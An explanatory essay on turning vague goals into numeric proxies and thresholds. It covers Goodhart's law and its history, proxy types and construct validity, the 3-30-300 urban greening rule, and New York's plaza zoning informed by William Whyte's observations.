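# Turning vague goals into numbers: how numeric proxies are written and how they fail

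## What it means to replace a vague goal with a number

A numeric specification is a requirement that defines success by a measurable quantity and a cut-off value. Governments write them for hospital waiting times and exam results, engineers for machines, city planners for public squares, and AI developers for the behaviour of their systems. The writer starts with an aim in ordinary words, such as a lively square or a safe system, and has to turn it into something a third party can count. The vocabulary of the practice is fairly recent. The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015) shows the use of "accountability" rising from about 1965 and that of "metrics", "benchmarks" and "performance indicators" from about 1985, with all four still rising in 2015.

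### From a sentence to a specification

*Taming Vagueness in Formal Applications*, a logic textbook page from UT Austin, gives an example from a factory. The specification "The line must shut down if the machine gets hot" is unacceptable, but it would be acceptable to require a shutdown if the compressor's internal temperature exceeds 150 F.

The first sentence states the goal, which is what people want, in ordinary and usually vague words. The compressor's internal temperature is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal. The threshold, 150 F, is the value of the proxy that separates passing from failing. A numeric specification is a requirement made up of a proxy, a threshold and a rule for measuring. By this definition, even the textbook's improved sentence is incomplete. It leaves out where in the compressor the sensor sits and whether a single reading of 151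 F is enough, so two factories could adopt it word for word and shut down at different times.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the same parts a simple mathematical form. Let *s* be a possible state of the system, G(*s*) how good that state really is for the person in charge, and M(*s*) the value of the proxy in that state. The person in charge does not know enough to act on G directly, so they permit a state whenever M(*s*) ≥ *c*, where *c* is the threshold. (For the compressor, where lower readings are better, M is the temperature with a minus sign and *c* = −150.) Because the test does not include G, it serves the goal only through the connection between M and G, which is an assumption about the world that may not last.

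Making a rule precise also changes its content, sometimes in ways its writer would not notice. UT Austin's second example replaces the sentence "An employee who has worked here a long time can retire" with a formula that lets an employee retire if and only if age plus years of employment is at least 80. A 48-year-old who has worked there for 30 years scores 78 and cannot retire, while a 79-year-old who joined last year scores 80 and can. The formula is clear, but in both cases it gives the opposite result to the sentence it replaced.

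A vague sentence can also be turned into more than one formula. An exercise on the same page gives several exact versions of the rule that only "rich people" may invest in a risky fund: a net worth above $10 million, a net worth above $100 million, or an annual income above $1 million. According to the answer key, any of them could be what somebody meant by "rich". The first two use the same proxy, net worth, with different thresholds, while the third uses income instead. A retired couple with a $12 million house and a small pension would pass the first test and fail the other two.

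### Why the exact line is partly a decision

The sorites paradox suggests that no measurement, however careful, could locate the temperature at which a machine becomes hot. The paradox takes its name from the Greek for "heap" and is usually credited to the fourth-century BC philosopher Eubulides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lays out the argument. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not; if two do not, then three do not. After 999,999 such steps, it follows that a million grains do not make a heap, which is false, although no single step looks wrong.

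The argument works on any word whose cases can be ordered by some quantity, with tiny differences between neighbours, a clear case at one end and a clear non-case at the other. "Hot" is such a word. A compressor at 70 F is not hot, and adding a tenth of a degree cannot make a compressor hot if it wasn't already. Repeating that step 3,300 times leads to the conclusion that a compressor at 400 F is not hot either.

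Most philosophers attribute vagueness to the meaning of words. On this view, a vague word has borderline cases, to which it neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply. Supervaluationists, who hold one version of this view, count a statement as true only if it is true on every admissible way of making the word precise. On their account, it is true that a compressor at 400 F is hot, but the same statement about one at 150 F may be neither true nor false, and an engineer who writes "150 F" has picked one of many admissible precise meanings. Epistemicists think instead that "hot" and "heap" have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, a position that even its defenders admit is hard to believe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The dispute matters less than one might expect to somebody drafting a specification, because even if the epistemicists are right, the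 drafter can't know the true boundary and still has to choose one.

Facts about the compressor limit the choice of threshold but don't settle it. Suppose that the seals begin to fail at 180 F and that the sensor can be off by ten degrees. Those facts rule out any threshold above 170 F. How far below 170 F to set it is a decision, because a lower threshold is safer but causes more needless shutdowns. If the threshold is 150 F, a temperature of 151 F is hardly more dangerous than one of 150 F, but holding to the threshold keeps small concessions from adding up. The reasoning is similar to what the philosopher Dorothy Edgington calls the dieter's paradox, in which one more chocolate never makes a difference worth caring about, so a dieter who judges each chocolate separately never stops.

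### What a number gains and what it leaves out

The most obvious benefit of using a number is that it helps people agree. Two operators who would argue about whether something is "hot" can read the same temperature on a gauge. Numbers also let people compare one month with another or one plant with another, which they couldn't do with separate judgements of "hot". And numbers make a requirement enforceable, because an outsider can show that it wasn't met.

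The people a number would bind understand this last effect well. The political blog No Right Turn (2017) quoted a press report about New Zealand's suicide prevention strategy. An expert panel wanted the strategy to aim for a 20 per cent cut in the total suicide rate over ten years. The health minister's office pushed for wording such as "reduce rates of suicide", which would not turn into an "accountability measure". Almost any fall would satisfy the vaguer phrase. The blog treats the episode as plain evasion, but the minister's position has some merit, because a government only partly controls how many people kill themselves, and a missed target could reflect a recession as easily as a bad policy.

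The same government did publicly commit to ten other targets, which groups of agencies shared, and published progress every six months. Canadian Government Executive's *Strengthen accountability for results* reports dramatic improvements in all ten areas by 2017. This is fair evidence that public numbers lead officials to act, but weaker evidence that the goals themselves were met. One of the ten was to make it easier for citizens to deal with government online, and a better figure shows that this happened only to the extent that the figure measures ease.

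Every specification drops information, some of it on purpose. The compressor rule treats 151 F and 300 F as the same failure, and 70 F and 149 F as the same pass. Other losses are accidental. If a bearing in the conveyor motor overheats while the compressor stays at 120 F, the rule keeps the line running, whereas an operator told to stop when "the machine gets hot" would have stopped it. City planners face the same tradeoff when they choose between vague and exact zoning rules.

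### Describing, setting a minimum, maximising

How much the omissions matter depends on how people use the number. An engineer may log the compressor's temperature only to describe how the machine behaves. A safety rule may set 150 F as a limit that the reading must not cross. Or the company may treat cooling as a quantity to maximise and pay its crews a bonus for every degree.

These uses differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how hard people or machines search for ways to improve the proxy. When the proxy is used only for description, nobody gains from one reading over another, so there is little reason to search. A minimum puts pressure on those who would otherwise fail, but only until they pass. A crew whose compressor passes at 140 F has no reason to cool it to 120 F. Under maximisation, the pressure continues because a better reading is always rewarded. The crew cleans the filters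 and improves the airflow, and when those improvements run out, it can still earn a bonus by pointing a fan at the sensor.

The difference between a minimum and a maximum is a matter of degree. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, a higher threshold *c* leaves fewer permitted states, and as *c* approaches the highest value anyone can reach, meeting the minimum becomes the same task as maximising the proxy. Competition has a similar effect. A university that admits everyone above a modest mark has set a minimum, but one that admits only the top hundred applicants makes each applicant maximise their mark, even if it publishes the lowest admitted mark as a "cut-off".

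People also turn existing statistics into targets. A statistic that analysts collected for description is an obvious candidate once it has proved reliable. This happened in British monetary policy in the early 1970s, and it led to the best-known statement about how measures fail.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Central banks at that time wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for a quantity that moved with incomes and prices and that they might be able to steer. Many settled on the money supply, but they still had to choose how to measure it. *Some Issues of Monetary Policy* (1980) points out that "money supply" refers to several distinct concepts, with numerous rival statistics for them. Britain had a narrow measure, M1, and a broad one, M3, which included many more interest-bearing deposits. Economists at the Bank of England had estimated equations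 that linked the money people held to their incomes and to interest rates. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, quotes an earlier Bank paper's conclusion that such equations were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy", and re-examines it in light of later events.

In 1971 the British authorities gave up direct limits on bank lending and relied more on interest rates. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate equations relating the money supply to incomes and interest rates. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience after the change "troublesome and at times unhappy". M3, a broad measure of money, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and its equation broke down within a couple of years. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, held up. Critics blamed lax policy,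 but Goodhart attributed much of the growth in M3 to the new rules, under which banks competed for deposits by offering better interest. Some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed, which added to M3 without anybody spending more.

Other countries had similar trouble. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and the property boom could have explained some general decline in the old relationships, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever aggregate each country had chosen as its target. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which hosted the conference, identifies his paper as the first reference to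 the law. Goodhart describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Goodhart's sentence is about statistics and control, and it can hold even if nobody cheats. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales may predict births a year or so later, and the correlation is real. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would disappear.

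Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, reached a harsher conclusion in the same decade. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures", and the more apt it will be, as Manheim and Garrabrant quote him, "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell thought that achievement tests were a valuable sign of what pupils had learned under normal teaching, but that once the scores became the goal of teaching, they lost that value and the teaching got worse as well. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

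The popular version came later than either. Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) restated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took the idea from Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities, and gave it the wording that people now quote, very often under Goodhart's name: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less and less between students as it becomes what everyone expects to get. Her wording is memorable but too strong, because it omits Goodhart's "tend to" and any mention of pressure. Taken literally, it is false of the compressor. After 150 F becomes a limit, the thermometer still measures temperature quite well, provided that nobody has both a reason and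 an opportunity to interfere with it.

A Goodhart effect is the weakening of the link between proxy and goal once people use the proxy to select or to steer. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that can produce it. Proxy failure is the worse case that Campbell had in mind, in which raising the proxy makes the goal worse. Gaming means raising the proxy by means that do not serve the goal. Hood and Piotrowska note in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that Goodhart's original formulation does not use the word. Their classic example is a Soviet cartoon from the 1950s, possibly apocryphal, about a nail factory that met its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. The factory did not lie, because it did make the nail, and it broke no explicit rule.

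### Three things to inspect

The problem with that nail is obvious at a glance, but few cases are so easy. Kay (1998), in *Living in a state of true accountability*, distinguishes holding people to account for how they made a decision from holding them to account for its outcome, and adds that either can happen before or after the event. He considers checks on procedure before the event counter-productive, and cites the civil service memo that goes to an enormous list of recipients before anyone may act. Numeric specifications can be inspected in three ways. Rule inspection means reading the specification to examine its proxy, threshold and method of measurement. Process inspection means examining how someone arrived at a result, for instance by checking whether a crew moved the sensor. Result inspection means looking at the outcome directly instead of relying on the reported number, as when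 an engineer opens the compressor to see whether the seals have burnt.

Inspectability is how easily others can do each of these, and it can be high for one and low for another. In the British case, the definition of M3 and the monthly total were both public, but the total did not show which deposits had begun as loans.

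## How to turn a vague goal into a measure and a threshold

The writer of a numeric specification makes six decisions: whom the goal serves, which properties to split it into, which indicator to use for each property, what unit and measurement rule to use, where to set the threshold, and what happens when somebody passes or fails. Each decision limits the later ones, although writers often return to the first decision when the final result looks odd.

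"Everyone should live near nature" is a popular but vague goal. Researchers have measured one numeric version of it, the 3-30-300 rule, in hundreds of cities. Konijnendijk (2022) sets out the rule in *Evidence-based guidelines for greener, healthier, more resilient neighbourhoods*. Everyone should be able to see at least three well-established trees from their home, school or workplace, live in a neighbourhood where tree canopy covers at least 30% of the ground, and have a public green space within 300 metres of home. Malmö, Zurich and Haarlem are among the cities that have included the rule in their greening plans (Bertassello, van der Velde and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing European cities with the 3-30-300 rule*).

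### From an idea to a score

Political scientists who study measurement distinguish four levels, from idea to number. The background concept is the loose collection of meanings people attach to a word. "Nature", for example, might mean a wood, a lawn, a river or birdsong. The systematised concept is the explicit definition a writer adopts. An indicator is a procedure for scoring cases against that definition. A score is the result for one case, such as 240 metres for a house in Leeds.

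Separating these levels shows what an argument is about. If two planners disagree about whether a river counts as nature, they disagree about the concept, and a better map won't settle it. If they agree that "near" means an easy walk but one of them measures in a straight line, they disagree about measurement, and evidence can help. *Opportunities and constraints of implementing the 3–30–300 rule for urban greening* (Owen, Fitch and colleagues, 2024) modelled the rule in Paris, Aarhus and the Croatian city of Velika Gorica, but changed the concept by counting grass, shrubs and water towards the 30%, as well as trees. That is a reasonable view of nature, but a city that reaches 30% on this definition could be far below 30% on Konijnendijk's.

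### Whom the goal serves and what it consists of

The word "everyone" has to be replaced with a countable population. Bertassello and colleagues counted residents, while Owen and colleagues counted residential buildings. Smith, Fleet and colleagues, in *Which trees matter most*, scored every building in the urban areas they studied in seven English cities, because their data did not show what each building was for. A warehouse therefore counts as much as a block of flats in their results. Counting residents fits the goal best, but it requires population figures for small areas, which many cities lack. Even a perfect count of residents gives the same weight to a person with a large garden and a person in a flat beside a main road. Smith and colleagues note that the rule measures equality and not equity, because it ignores income and air pollution.

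Konijnendijk split the goal into three properties, which correspond to three kinds of contact with nature: seeing it, living among it, and using it for recreation. By contrast, the Singapore Index, a scoring system for urban biodiversity, has 23 indicators. A long list covers more of the goal, but Konijnendijk wanted a rule short enough for residents and councillors to remember.

It also helps to check that each property adds information, because if two always rose and fell together, one would be enough. In the English cities, they did not always do so. Trees in private gardens best explained which areas passed the three-tree test, while woodland best explained canopy cover. The difference is extreme in the Czech city of Olomouc, where *Towards greener cities* (Wagner, Květoňová and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all residential buildings have three trees in view, but no neighbourhood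 has more than 22% canopy. Local tests also detect shortages that city-wide averages hide. *Major Australian cities fail international tree canopy goals* (Zheng, 2024) reports that a municipality with almost treeless streets and a few well-forested parks can do well on city-wide canopy and still fail the "3" and the "30".

### Three kinds of proxy

Each property now needs an indicator, which will nearly always be a proxy. To see the different ways proxies can go wrong, suppose the goal is G = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, where each x is a property that matters and each a is how much it matters.

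A partial proxy counts only some of what matters. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of using income to measure socioeconomic status. Status also depends on wealth, education and occupation, so a wealthy artist with a low income would score too low. Distance to a park is a partial proxy for having a usable park, because it leaves out upkeep, safety, opening hours and fences.

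A misweighted proxy counts all the properties but in the wrong proportions: M = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃. Composite scores often have this problem. Smith and colleagues gave each building up to three points for each part of the 3-30-300 rule, nine in all, while an earlier team used a ten-point scale with up to four points for canopy. With equal weights, Stoke-on-Trent had the highest average of the seven English cities, 4.9. It ranked first because of its parks, though it was among the worst of the seven for both visible trees and canopy. Giving canopy more weight would reduce its lead and might remove it. Neither team based its weights on a measurement of how much residents gain from each part.

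A merely correlated proxy has tended to move with the goal but is not part of it. Some American health systems wanted to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest care needs, but used models that predicted patients' future costs rather than their needs. Sicker patients usually cost more, but cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Jacobs and Wallach report that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

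A proxy is merely correlated with the goal if raising it, while everything else stays the same, would not improve the goal. If a poor family's income rises, its economic position improves, even though income is only part of that position. If a patient's bill rises and nothing else changes, the patient needs no more care than before. A merely correlated proxy can still be good enough for a forecast, but it is a poor target to give people.

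### Testing whether the indicator captures the goal

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, and a writer supports a claim of validity with several kinds of evidence. They distinguish it from reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar outputs. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast, so the model was unreliable, whatever it was measuring. Canopy surveys can be unreliable too, though less severely. Trees carry fewer and smaller leaves in spring, so a spring survey can show less canopy than a summer survey of the same street. Smith and colleagues used only data from June to September.

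*Measurement and Fairness* combines seven aspects of construct validity from political science, education and psychology. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' output. The table lists a question for each aspect and what the greening studies suggest about the 3-30-300 rule.

| Aspect | Question to ask | The 3-30-300 rule |
|---|---|---|
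| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Dense city centres score badly, as one would expect |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover what matters, and only that? | It leaves out the quality of parks, and water |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Straight-line and walking measures of park access agree only in part |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | Richer and more humid cities score higher |
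| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into no part of it? | Early work links meeting the rule to better mental health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it bear out what people have good reason to believe about the concept? | Cities that score higher have slightly weaker heat islands |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | New greenery can raise property values and push poorer residents out |

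Some of these answers are weaker than the studies suggest. Bertassello and colleagues measured park access by straight-line distance and compared their results with a European Commission study of access within a 400-metre walk. They describe the correlation as strong and as a sign that their method is robust. The R² was 0.37, so one measure accounts for about 37% of the variation in the other. The two are related, but many cities would rank differently depending on which measure was used.

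The link with wealth is harder to interpret. If richer people live among more trees, a good measure should show it. But if someone uses the score to argue that trees make people healthier, wealth could explain part of the difference in health.

### Fixing the unit and the measuring rule

Requirements engineers, who write specifications for software and machines, have standard forms for this step. In the Volere method, developed by Suzanne and James Robertson, each requirement carries a plain description, a rationale and a "fit criterion", which is a test that shows whether a finished product meets it. Keeping the rationale beside the test lets a later reader see when the two have drifted apart. Tom Gilb, a systems engineer, divides the number itself into a scale, a meter and a target. The scale says what the number counts, the meter says how to take the reading, and the target says what value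 to reach and by when. An invented entry for park access might look like this:

- Scale: the percentage of residents who can walk from their front door to an entrance of a public green space of at least one hectare in 300 metres or less.
- Meter: a route calculation for every home address, on the current footpath map, each June.
- Target: 60% by 2032.

The entry has two thresholds, 300 metres for each home and 60% for the city. Konijnendijk's rule applies to every resident, so its threshold for the city is 100%.

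People tend to neglect the meter, the method used to take the measurement, and a bad one can make a good scale misleading. Britain's Universal Credit system used a sensible scale, a claimant's monthly income, but measured it over the wrong dates, in a rolling month that began with the claim. Jacobs and Wallach recount that someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could have both payments counted in the same month, appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit.

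The share of buildings that count as near a park can depend heavily on how distance is measured. Smith and colleagues applied the 300-metre threshold in two ways. For the simple test, they drew a 300-metre band around every green space of at least one hectare and passed any building that touched it. For the detailed test, they calculated the walking route from each building to the nearest access point. On average, 58.2% of buildings passed the simple test and 29.4% passed the detailed one. One building illustrated in the paper is inside the band but a 459-metre walk from the nearest access point.

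Street layout accounts for some of the gap. On a square grid, the area within a 300-metre walk of a gate is a diamond about 64% (2/π) the size of a circle with a 300-metre radius. If homes were spread evenly, a grid would therefore cut the pass rate by at most about 36%, but in the English cities the rate fell by half. Dead ends and winding streets may explain part of the rest. The endpoints also differed, because the band started at the edge of the park, while the walking route had to reach an access point, which could be on the far side.

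There are good arguments for measuring the distance to a park in a straight line. *Does parkland influence walking*, a study of Melbourne, points out that most parks have no barrier around them, that people take short cuts across open ground, and that a walking zone drawn along roads can stop at the road beside a park and miss the park itself. Straight lines also need much less data, and they remain common. *AGORA cities* (2026), for example, used 300-metre bands in Bologna and Florence. But for a park with a fence and two gates, a walking route is plainly closer to what "access" means. A writer who has to use straight lines could check a sample of real routes and set a shorter distance to compensate.

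Visible trees are even harder to measure. In their simple method, Smith and colleagues counted trees near each building, and 81.7% of buildings passed. In their detailed method, they placed imaginary windows every five metres along the walls and removed any line of sight that crossed another building, which lowered the figure to 59.3%. Owen and colleagues used land-cover maps with five-metre squares and treated two squares of tree cover within 30 metres as three trees.

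| Place and source | 3 trees | 30% canopy | 300 m to a green space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven English cities, simple method (Smith and colleagues) | 81.7% of buildings | 6.2% | 58.2%, straight line |
| Seven English cities, detailed method (Smith and colleagues) | 59.3% of buildings | 6.2% | 29.4%, walking route |
| 862 European cities (Bertassello and colleagues) | 46.7% of residents | 28% | 57%, straight line |
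| Olomouc (Wagner and colleagues) | nearly all residential buildings | none | about 25%, within a 300 m radius |

Canopy is the hardest part to meet in every row, and *Airborne assessment uncovers socioeconomic stratification of urban nature in England* (2025) found the same for England as a whole. That conclusion seems safe, but comparisons between places are much less so, because the difference between the 57% for Europe and the 29.4% for England comes mostly from different measuring rules.

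"Neighbourhood" has no agreed definition either. Smith and colleagues used census areas of 1,000 to 3,000 people, and Bertassello and colleagues used squares one kilometre across. When Bertassello and colleagues varied their settings for trees and neighbourhoods, the share of Europeans who met all three parts ranged from 9.3% to 13.5%. In a few cities, such as Essen and Gdansk, the share changed by about 20 percentage points. They used the highest overall figure in their main results and say so in the methods. A city that uses the rule to judge itself should fix the settings before it sees the results.

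### Setting the threshold

The easiest threshold to defend is a natural break, where the effect changes sharply, because the cases on either side of it differ. Konijnendijk cites a study that found substantial cooling only where local tree canopy reached at least 40%, so someone who cared mainly about summer heat would have a reason to choose 40% over 30%. Most quantities have no such break, and a writer who looks for one in noisy data is likely to mistake noise for a break.

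Another method is to measure examples that people already regard as successes and set the threshold so that most of them pass. New York's seating rules for plazas came partly from watching which plazas people used. Suppose that twenty well-liked neighbourhoods have between 18% and 45% tree canopy, and that eighteen of them have at least 21%. Those eighteen show that a threshold of 21% is achievable. The writer also has to measure some disliked neighbourhoods, because if most of those have at least 21% canopy too, the threshold doesn't distinguish them from the well-liked ones.

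A writer can also set a threshold by deciding how much harm is acceptable and finding the value of the measure that keeps harm below that level. If a compressor's seals fail at a known temperature, for example, the limit is set below that temperature. Bertassello and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% tree cover would cool cities by 0.4 °C on average and could prevent up to 1.84% of premature summer deaths. With similar estimates for 20% and 40%, a health ministry could choose a canopy level by the number of deaths it was willing to accept. This is probably the most honest method when lives are at stake, but it requires estimates for a range of levels and an official who will say publicly how many deaths are acceptable.

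When parties negotiate a threshold, they settle on one they think they can deliver. An advisory network suggests at least 20% tree canopy for English towns. Manchester plans to go from 18.8% to 21.8% by 2050, York from 10.8% to 13%, and Leeds from 17% to 33%. These targets mainly reflect starting points and ambition, since people in York do not need less shade than people in Leeds. American Forests, a conservation group, withdrew its 40% recommendation partly because many American cities would struggle to reach it. People are more likely to plant trees if they consider the target possible, but that is not evidence of how much canopy is enough.

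Finally, a writer can pick a round number. Konijnendijk took as his model an older guideline for protecting city trees against pests, under which no more than 10% of trees should belong to one species, 20% to one genus and 30% to one family. Many cities adopted it on limited evidence, and he thinks its simplicity is the likely reason. Rounding does little harm where the effect changes gradually, because 30% and 32% are then almost equally good. Near a sharp change, though, rounding down slightly may lose most of the benefit.

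### The evidence behind 3, 30 and 300

Konijnendijk says that no scientific evidence supports the number three. He chose it because it goes well with 30 and 300. There is also little research on whether views of green space improve mental wellbeing. *The relationship between greenspace and the mental wellbeing of adults*, a systematic review, found three papers on such views and rated the evidence inadequate, although the results leaned towards a benefit. A Brussels study that Konijnendijk cites suggests that a few large trees do more for mental health than many small ones. If that is right, crown size would be a better indicator than the number of trees.

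The 30% figure has much better support, though the evidence doesn't establish it as a boundary. One of its main sources, *Association of Urban Green Space With Mental Health and General Health* (Astell-Burt and Feng, 2019), followed 46,786 adults over 45 in Sydney, Wollongong and Newcastle for about six years. People with at least 30% canopy around their homes had 31% lower odds of developing psychological distress than people with less than 10%, after adjustment for age, sex, income, education and other factors. The study found no such difference in diagnosed depression or anxiety.

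The comparison could not show that 30% was a special threshold, because the researchers had grouped canopy into bands and "30% or more" was the top one. Before adjustment, the share of people in high distress at the start of the study was 8.4% in the lowest band (under 10% canopy) and 6.0%, 4.4% and 3.3% in the next three. The largest drop was between the two lowest bands, and there was no sharp drop at 30%. On these figures, a city might do more good by raising its barest districts from 5% to 15% than by raising others from 25% to 30%, though only the second change would bring more districts up to the threshold.

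Astell-Burt and Feng measured canopy within 1.6 kilometres of home by road, a much larger area than most of the neighbourhoods to which cities apply the rule. They also found that people with 30% or more grass nearby had 71% higher odds of distress at the start of the study. Konijnendijk allows other vegetation to count where trees struggle to grow. That may be sensible in a desert, but this study gives no reason to think that grass will bring the same benefit.

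Konijnendijk relies for the 300 metres on the European office of the World Health Organization, which reviewed the evidence and recommended a green space of at least one hectare within that distance. He adds that studies often give a range of 300 to 500 metres for frequent visits. The systematic review found eight studies of access and mental wellbeing, all looking at people at a single point in time. One measured straight-line distance and found a weak association.

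Other bodies set different thresholds. Natural England, a public agency, uses two hectares within 300 metres, a Flemish standard uses one hectare within 400 metres, and ISGlobal's *What does the universal access to green spaces indicator refer to* gives half a hectare within 300 metres. The minimum size matters a good deal, since including parks below half a hectare let 21% more buildings in New York pass. Residents of Luxembourg City, Brussels and Rouen told researchers they would travel 1.4 to 1.9 kilometres to a green space. So 300 metres is a fair guess at the distance within which people go often, but a poor guide to how far they are willing to go.

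### Deciding what passing and failing lead to

A city can publish its results, use them to decide where to plant, make them a condition of planning permission, or attach money to them. The choice affects how strict the combined test should be. Requiring a building to meet several moderate thresholds at once can create an extreme one that nobody intended. Only 1.2% of buildings in the seven English cities meet all three parts of the 3-30-300 rule. This is close to the 1.1% expected if the three results were independent (61.8% × 6.2% × 29.4%, where 61.8% is the detailed three-tree result at a viewing distance of 50 metres).

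A test that almost everyone fails is of little use for setting priorities. In York, no building that Smith and colleagues studied was in a neighbourhood with 30% canopy, so the council cannot use the canopy pass rate to decide where to begin. It can use their nine-point score, which separates a street with 8% canopy from one with 25%. ISGlobal likewise scores park access from 0 to 10. Graded scores bring back the problem of choosing weights, and they are harder to enforce because they don't define a clear failure.

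Making the rule binding would require cities to convert a lot of land. Owen and colleagues estimated that full compliance would mean turning 12.6% of the urban area of Paris, 10% of Aarhus and 18.4% of Velika Gorica into grass or trees, even with water and grass counted towards the 30%. Konijnendijk presents the rule as guidance for cities to adapt, and suggests that a city which can't meet one part should still pursue the others. Florence adopted the rule in a green plan in March 2025 and aims to add 50,000 trees and shrubs by 2030, according to European Data Journalism Network's *Mapping greenery in Europe*. The planting total is a new proxy, and its usefulness depends on how many of those plants are where people live.

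Higher stakes also call for a stricter measuring rule, partly because people change what they do near a threshold once failing has consequences. In the English study, the typical neighbourhood's score ranged from 4.0 to 6.1 out of nine depending only on the method, and Smith and colleagues say this difference could decide whether a neighbourhood gets help. A council that only wants to map its greener and barer districts can accept that variation, but one that plans to allocate money by score should first decide whether the 300 metres is measured in a straight line or along the walking route to the entrance.

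## A planning case: making New York's plazas usable, 1961 to 2026

Since 1961, New York City has let developers who add a plaza build more floor area than the zoning would otherwise allow. The building's owner must then keep the plaza open to the public. The goal, a plaza that people want to use, has stayed roughly the same. The city has several times rewritten the numbers it uses as a proxy for that goal, most thoroughly in 1975 and 2007.

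### The 1961 bonus

Under the 1961 rules, developers could build ten extra square feet of commercial floor space for each square foot of plaza they provided. Whyte (1980), in *The Social Life of Small Urban Spaces*, reports that the developers of every new office building did so, and that by 1972 the city had gained about 20 acres of plazas and similar spaces. At the full rate, 20 acres of plaza would allow about 8.7 million square feet of extra office space.

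The rules defined a plaza by its size, its street frontage and the objects allowed in it. They permitted objects such as fountains, statues, flagpoles, awnings and steps, but not trees, seating or lighting (New York City Planning Commission, 2007). Developers built 166 plazas under these rules, which the city withdrew in 1975.

The plaza of the Seagram Building, an office tower finished in 1958, partly inspired the 1961 rules. It had no benches, but on a good day 150 people might sit on its ledges and steps, which its architect, Ludwig Mies van der Rohe, had never imagined. The rules rewarded the open space and ignored the ledges, so plaza area was only a partial proxy for a usable plaza. Developers had a strong reason to provide area but none to provide seating. In the middle of a sunny lunch hour, Whyte's observers found an average of four people sitting per 1,000 square feet. The Planning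 Commission itself complained in April 1975 that too many of the spaces were "unadorned and sterile strips of cement", according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the City's Oversight over Privately Owned Public Spaces* (2017).

Whyte says that no law stopped builders from providing better plazas, which is hard to reconcile with a zoning text that ruled out seating. Both accounts may be partly right. A builder who wanted amenities outside the permitted list had to seek a special permit and deal with several city agencies, but any builder could make a wall low enough to sit on.

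### What Whyte counted

William H. Whyte, a writer on cities, set up a small research group in 1970 to watch how people used New York's streets, parks and playgrounds. He persuaded Donald Elliott, the chairman of the City Planning Commission, to spend a weekend watching films of used and unused plazas. Elliott thought tougher zoning was justified, provided Whyte could find out why the good plazas worked and turn the answer into hard guidelines.

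The group studied 16 plazas and three small parks. It mounted time-lapse cameras above them, interviewed visitors, and drew maps, each taking about five minutes, that marked every sitter as male or female, alone or with others. Whyte then ranked the plazas by the number of people sitting at the busiest time. The counts ranged from 160 at 77 Water Street to 17 at 280 Park Avenue. Most of the plazas were on major avenues, close to buses and subways, with plenty of people walking past, so location explained little of the gap.

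Sunlight affected plaza use less than it first appeared to. In the group's first film of the Seagram plaza, sitters followed a wedge of sun across the paving around noon. In June, when the air was a little warmer, they no longer followed it. A new office building later cut off much of the sunlight in Paley Park, a small park in midtown, and people used the park about as much as before.

A plaza's shape, size and beauty did not reliably predict how many people used it. Urban designers hoped shape would matter, because they wanted to deny the bonus to "strip plazas", spaces more than three times as long as they were wide. Most strips were empty, but so were some square plazas, and one of the five most popular sitting places in the city was a long, narrow indentation in a building. Some of the larger plazas had crowds and others had hardly anyone. The elegant Seagram plaza was full, and so was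 77 Water Street, which some architects considered kitsch.

The amount of sitting space came closest to explaining how much people used a plaza. On the best-used plazas it covered between 6% and 10% of the open area, and the popular plazas generally had much more of it than the others. The relationship was rough, partly because a foot of concrete ledge counted as much as a foot of comfortable bench. Whyte considered awarding extra points for backrests and armrests, which would have made the relationship on his chart look closer, but rejected the idea as too manipulative: "Once you start working backwards this way, there's no end to it." He was right, because with fewer than twenty sites and a free choice of weights, he could have made many different explanations fit.

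Whyte also warned that, without a control, he could not be sure of cause and effect. An architect who cares about a plaza may provide better trees, steps and shelter as well as more seats, and any of these could draw the crowd. But Whyte could say that sitting space is a prerequisite, because even the finest fountain can't induce people to sit where there is nowhere to sit. This is a good argument for requiring a minimum amount of seating, but it gives no reason to think that doubling the seats would double the sitters, and Whyte thought it probably wouldn't.

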